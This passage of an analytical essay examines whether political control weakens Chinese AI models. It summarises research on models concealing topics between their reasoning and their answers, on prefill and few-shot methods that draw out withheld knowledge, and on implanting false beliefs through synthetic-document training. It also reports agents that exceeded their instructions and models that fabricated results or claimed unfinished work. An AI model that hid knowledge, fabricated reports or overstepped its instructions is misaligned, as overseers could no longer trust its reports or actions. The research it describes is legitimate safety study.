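Russia and the Gulf states both exercise political control, but they have different resources for building AI. Russia's main models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the search company Yandex. Their developers face Western sanctions on chips, and Russia has lost many programmers since 2022. The United Arab Emirates also restricts political speech, but it has plenty of money and much better access to American chips. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. No model from these countries beat Mistral's in the ranking Downing describes, although the ranking may not include every Russian model.

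China has far more AI engineers than Russia or the Emirates, which may be why its AI is so much better despite stricter rules for chatbots. But three countries that differ in so many ways are too few to work out how much political control itself weakens their AI. Comparing Russia with France would mostly measure the effect of sanctions, and comparing the Emirates with France would mostly measure the effect of how long each has had strong universities.

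### Before and after the 2023 rules

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed since China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023. Stanford's AI Index, as The Next Web reports, put it at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, depending on the test, and at 2.7 percent in its 2026 edition. If the rules had done serious general damage, the gap should have widened.

This is evidence against a large and immediate loss, but weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese companies had only just begun building chatbots in May 2023, so they would probably have caught up quickly under any rules. Scores also bunch together as the best models approach the maximum, which narrows the measured gap. Even if the gap had widened, it would have been hard to attribute that to censorship, because the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, two months after the rules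 began. And Chinese internet companies had worked under political control for years before 2023, so the comparison can at best show only the effect of the new rules.

### How large could the political cost be?

The lag combines several delays with one saving:

measured lag = delay from politics + delay from other causes − time saved by following others

Suppose the lag is 8 months, other causes such as scarce chips delay a Chinese company by 10 months, and following American companies saves it 5. Politics must account for the other 3 months. If the other causes delayed the company by only 4 months, politics would account for 9, which is more than the whole lag. So the lag is an upper limit on the delay from politics only if the other causes add at least as much time as following others saves.

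Chinese developers have much less private money and computing power than their American rivals. Amazon and Mistral, like Chinese companies, could learn from published research and other companies' open models, but they still fell a long way behind. Chinese companies may save more time than either by learning from others' work, though, because an American or French company that secretly copied a rival model's answers would be easier to sue.

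On that assumption, political control has set the best Chinese models back by at most about eight months, which is V4 Pro's lag on CAISI's measure, or about three months on Raschka's measure. The real figure is probably much lower, because a delay of eight months from political control would mean that having fewer chips and less money made no net difference. A delay of anywhere from zero to two months would fit the evidence.

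The limit covers every route by which politics could slow development, including damage to weights, use of engineers' time and loss of talent to other countries. But it applies only to abilities that the tests measure, so a model could be useless for studying Chinese politics without falling further behind on any of these indexes. The limit should also be higher if American companies were holding back their most capable models in July 2026, as scaling01 suspects, because the true lag would then have been longer than it looked.

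### Does censorship drive away foreign customers?

Censorship could cost China sales without making its models less capable, which is the main point of the East Asia Forum article that calls censorship a "stability tax". DeepSeek's app had an estimated 171 million downloads in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). If downloads continue at that rate, the 2026 total will be about 59 percent lower than the 2025 total. Most people outside China still use American chatbots, and most large companies buy from American providers. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have kept DeepSeek out of government systems.

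Little of this is clearly due to censorship. DeepSeek's app was a worldwide novelty in January 2025, and its popularity was likely to fall however it answered questions about Taiwan. Governments that ban it usually worry that users' data will reach the Chinese state, so they would probably ban an uncensored version too. Those bans are still a disadvantage of operating under a powerful party, but relaxing the rules on what chatbots may say wouldn't remove it.

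Censorship has put off developers much less than consumers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have shown they can compete on the world market despite censorship. The use of Qwen by companies such as Airbnb supports this. A company that wants a model to sort customer complaints has little reason to care how the model answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and if the company does care, it can retrain an open-weight model.

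Price seems to matter more to these customers. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but ranked above it in a popular comparison of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, found that Chinese models could be up to 17 times cheaper than similar American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

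Differences between Chinese models also suggest that censorship has little effect on how many developers download them. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own. Yet Kimi was fairly uncensored in English, while R1 was notorious for refusing to discuss Chinese politics. R1's fame as the first Chinese model to rival the best American ones probably affected downloads far more than censorship did.

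Lost sales could still reduce capability in the long run, because revenue pays for chips and researchers. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI. If distrust keeps Chinese companies out of the most profitable foreign markets, or forces them to charge less, they will have less to spend on their next models. Nobody has estimated how much of the discount distrust explains. Some of it comes from efficient models, a deliberate effort to win users, and competition from others who run the weights these companies give away.

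## Does obedience become easier or harder to secure as models grow more capable?

Chinese developers have kept political control over their models as those models improved from weak chatbots to near-frontier systems. That control may not last, because a method that works on one generation could fail on the next.

*AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism*, Cameron Berg's 2026 essay in the Wall Street Journal, argues that control will get harder. To predict the arguments in its training text, a model has to learn what coherent thinking looks like, and Berg sees no way to confine that skill to approved subjects. Lukianoff and Thierer, who endorse the essay, add that better systems encourage their users to test claims and notice contradictions. Control may also get harder because models learn from text from around the world, including foreign accounts of events that their developers want them to deny,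 and because they can work on long tasks, where no filter checks every step.

The opposite argument is that following an official line is a skill. A weak model can't reliably tell a harmless question about farming from a sensitive one about famine, or write an account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests that will satisfy an inspector. A more capable model can work out what officials want without an explicit rule, and can change the subject without the user noticing. Successive generations of Qwen fit this argument, since they refused less often and repeated the state's account more.

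### What R1 left out of its answers

DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics. For another 72, about one in nine, the reasoning contained some of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred with 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

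Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers used words such as "government", "law" and "data" less often than V3's replies did, and on broad themes they more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. The comparison is shaky because V3's replies also often contained words like "review", "suggestion" and "improve" that R1's answers lacked, so V3 may sometimes have been critiquing the reasoning instead of answering the question.

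The 72 evasive answers are better evidence. Still, a keyword in the reasoning may mean only that R1 had restated the question, and the researchers used DeepSeek's own service, where a filter might have changed the result. The audit shows that the subject dropped out between the reasoning and the answer, but not how much R1 knew about it.

Anyone who can read the model's reasoning can catch this kind of concealment. A developer can prevent detection by hiding the reasoning or by training it to follow the official line too. R1's reasoning sometimes follows that line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that, on a question about Taiwan, R1's reasoning included the claim that the island had belonged to China "since ancient times".

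Ju-Chun Ko, the member of Taiwan's parliament who wrote that paper, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. To pass a question, a model had to answer it without Beijing's stock phrases and acknowledge that Taiwan governs itself. In Chinese, DeepSeek Chat passed five questions and R1, a later model built for reasoning, passed none. In English, Chat passed one and R1 again passed none. Among Alibaba's models, Qwen 2.5 72B passed three questions in Chinese and the newer Qwen3 Max passed none. Ko concludes that DeepSeek's more advanced reasoning came with more thorough censorship.

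Ten questions are too few to establish that. If the two DeepSeek models were equally likely to pass, a five-to-nothing split would occur about one time in 16. Ko did most of the scoring, and the standard for passing includes a position on Taiwan's sovereignty that Beijing disputes. Several of Qwen3 Max's failures were server error messages, which aren't evidence of how the model reasons. The later models may also have had more political training. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.2, passed all ten questions in both languages, so greater ability doesn't by itself bring a model closer to Beijing's view.

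*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* compared seven models on 3,600 political prompts and found that the number of parameters had no effect on refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 percent of the prompts, while the similarly sized OLMo 7B refused 21 percent and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 32 percent. The study attributes such differences to the developers' safety training. The models it tested are old, size is only a rough guide to capability, and counting refusals does not measure propaganda in the answers that models do give.

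Newer models don't show a steady trend either. In Ozerov's ranking from October 2026, R1 was more favourable to Beijing than the far more capable Chinese models that came after it, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash refuses often, so its exact rank depends on how one scores refusals. Together, these results suggest that a model's obedience depends more on its developer's choices than on its ability.

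### Knowing the truth and withholding it

A model can give a false answer because it learned only the falsehood, or because it learned the truth and then learned not to state it. Both kinds of model might say the same thing about June 1989 when asked directly. They differ when the question is asked in an unexpected way, or when a task depends on the answer without mentioning it.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often withhold the truth. They asked two of these models 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, ten times each. The models frequently made false claims but occasionally answered correctly, which they could hardly have done without the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false,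 it did almost as well as an uncensored model given the same task. However, the researchers deliberately chose questions that produced both true and false answers, so the results don't show how much the models know about censored subjects in general.

Several methods brought out more of the truth:

- The researchers dropped the chat format and gave the model a document to continue. In the document, a "censored Chinese AI" had already given the party's answer, and the next speaker was an "Unbiased AI".
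- They showed the model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before asking the political one.
- They trained the model to be honest about other subjects.

None of these methods removed every false answer. The most effective ones also worked on R1 and on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, so they can draw out withheld information from much larger models too.

The third result is awkward for a censor because a company whose model invents sources or test results has a commercial reason to train it to be honest, and that training may also make the model less politically obedient.

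Casademunt and colleagues also compared the Qwen models' answers with and without reasoning and found no significant difference in honesty. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning will lead a model away from the official line, at least for models of this size. A model that has learned to give a certain answer can use its reasoning to prepare it.

### Teaching a model to believe a falsehood

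A developer who wants to stop these leaks could try to change what the model believes. "Believes" here describes how the model behaves. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) says that a model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned normally.

The researchers implanted 24 falsehoods, generally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, a language model described a world in which the falsehood was true and then wrote 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

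One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the trained model used the higher figure when it wrote software for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. For most of the 24 falsehoods, the models applied what they had learned in tasks like these. Training in English also affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

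Most of the beliefs survived questioning. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the beliefs weakened only slightly. In a four-turn debate with another AI that pointed out contradictions, the models often argued back with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help the models reject the beliefs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

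Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the wrong law in physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Falsehoods that a model had rated as more likely before training tended to be more stable afterwards.

An official account of a recent or obscure event should therefore be fairly easy to implant. Denying the Tiananmen massacre should be harder, because a model's training text describes it so often. An official history is also a large set of connected claims, while Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts.

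Greater capability might make it easier or harder to implant beliefs in a model. In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed implanted falsehoods at least as firmly as smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), who worked with models of up to 27 billion parameters in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, warn that this pattern may not last, because more capable models start with stronger knowledge and may be better at noticing when a falsehood conflicts with it.

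Sutradhar and Roger also built a model that can be given new falsehoods without further training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a special field before each document. They could then write a new false fact in that field, and the model would often treat it as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the field rose from 9 percent to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts. When a user argued back, these beliefs held up less well than beliefs implanted in the ordinary way. They developed the method for safety tests, but a censor could use it to change the official line by editing a sentence.

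### What happens to related knowledge

A false belief changes a model's answers to questions that depend on it. The model with the wrong law of gravity also gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Implanted facts can turn up in unrelated conversations. A model trained on a false story about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, brought up the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments in general. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data and marking the invented documents with a special label greatly reduced this.

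Sutradhar and Roger found a broader kind of damage. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, using 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, some famous, like Hogwarts, and some newly invented. They scored each model as follows:

score = average probability of "real" for real things − average probability of "real" for fictional things

A model that gave real things 95 percent and fictional things 10 percent would score 0.85, and one that couldn't tell them apart would score 0. Models with one implanted falsehood lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their results on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed. The model that took its false facts from the special field kept most of that ability. A government that orders false beliefs could therefore make a model worse at recognising what exists while seeing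 little change in the usual scores.

Training a model to withhold the truth may reduce its capability less than training it on a falsehood, because the knowledge stays intact. China officially reported its 1958 grain harvest as 375 million tonnes, then later revised the figure to about 200 million. For a population of roughly 650 million, that lowered the harvest from 577 kilograms per person to 308. A model trained to treat the first figure as true would make errors in every calculation that used it, including how much grain the state could safely take from the villages. If the model had learned the second figure but avoided stating it, it could still advise the state to take less.

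Slocum and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to assert something without making the model believe it. They trained a model on conversations in which its instructions described a set of claims as false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions, the model answered truthfully again.

But these studies did not test whether a censored model actually uses forbidden knowledge in its unstated calculations. The advantage would also shrink if a developer trained the model's reasoning to follow the official line, because the model would then calculate with the false figure. Training a model to deny what it still rates as true may also cause the emergent misalignment seen in earlier experiments.

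### Obedience in agents

An obedient AI agent has to act as the regime wants, as well as say the right thing. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that autocrats currently need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, while AI might have none. Truex also mentions a test in which Andy Hall found that users could eventually coax AI models into helping with authoritarian tasks. Molly Roberts worries that many of the same requests could come from police investigating ordinary crimes, which would make it hard to train models to refuse them.

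However, a model that is willing to help may still be unreliable. In several cases in 2026, leading laboratories' own agents exceeded their instructions. Models have also failed to be honest in simpler ways. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks it had not done. These failures had nothing to do with politics, and the companies had strong reasons to prevent them. A government that gave orders to such systems would have the same problem.

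Long tasks make it worse. If an agent has the same chance of following its instructions at every step, and one lapse doesn't affect the next, then:

chance of no lapse = (chance of following instructions at each step)^(number of steps)

An agent that follows its instructions at 99.9 percent of steps has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a lapse. This is only a rough guide, because real lapses tend to cluster and most would be harmless. But China's tests pass a chatbot if 90 percent of its sampled answers are acceptable, a standard that would be useless for an agent with access to police records. Better models should make fewer mistakes at each step, but they also get longer tasks and wider access, and they can find more ways around obstacles, including those their developers put there deliberately.

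Chinese models followed the official line less in Ozerov's tests of coding agents, but implanted beliefs may carry over better to such work. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents containing false facts, and the models used those facts in tasks with software tools. A regime could get more consistent agents this way, but they would act on the falsehoods as well as repeat them. An agent that believed a false harvest figure, for example, might order the wrong amount of grain.

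False beliefs also don't determine whom an agent should obey. Local officials in Henan reportedly used health codes to stop bank customers from protesting, and an agent that did everything its user asked would have helped the officials. Beijing might have preferred an agent that reported them. That agent would need to judge when an official's order conflicts with the leadership's wishes, and the leadership would have to trust its judgement.

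### Will AI undermine one-party rule?

Berg thinks the party's task is ultimately impossible. The party's older censorship worked by controlling the channels through which information spread, such as websites and search engines. A chatbot holds a separate conversation with each user, who can take it to any topic. Berg points to early failures. In 2017 BabyQ, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, said that it did not love the Communist Party, and a Microsoft chatbot on the same platform said that its "China Dream" was to move to the United States. In February 2023 ChatYuan called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and was suspended within 72 hours of its launch.

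These chatbots were primitive, so they are better evidence that weak models are hard to control than that strong models are hard to control. The conversations are also less private than Berg suggests, because on an approved Chinese service they pass through the company's computers and often its filters.

Berg also cites European scientists who compressed R1, removed its censorship and found that it answered freely. This supports the view that the censorship had blocked answers R1 could already give. But the scientists had the weights and the skill to alter them, which ordinary users of DeepSeek's app lack.

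Berg also argues that a system trained on lies will never be as capable as an honest one, and cites Pan and Xu's finding that the gap between Chinese and American models shrinks on less sensitive questions. But that finding is about answers on Chinese politics, not mathematics or coding.

In Truex's interview, Roberts replies that people once made similar predictions about social media. Activists used it to organise, but governments also used it for repression. Roberts also thinks AI is making information more centralised, as it was when most people relied on a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT, and most people will then use a domestic model such as DeepSeek's. Governments can also influence foreign models. Roberts says Russia has put large numbers of websites online so that developers will collect them as training data.

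In the same interview, Jennifer Pan sees more hope in open weights. If every Chinese model were closed, the companies that complied with the government would control how people used them. Because many are open, people can retrain them to weaken their political limits. Roberts adds that a few citizens with AI agents could search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, work that once needed the kind of organisation China has largely suppressed over the past 15 to 20 years.

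Uncensored models would help determined people most, because a person has to want one enough to find it and run it. As approved chatbots get better at everything except censored topics, fewer people may bother.
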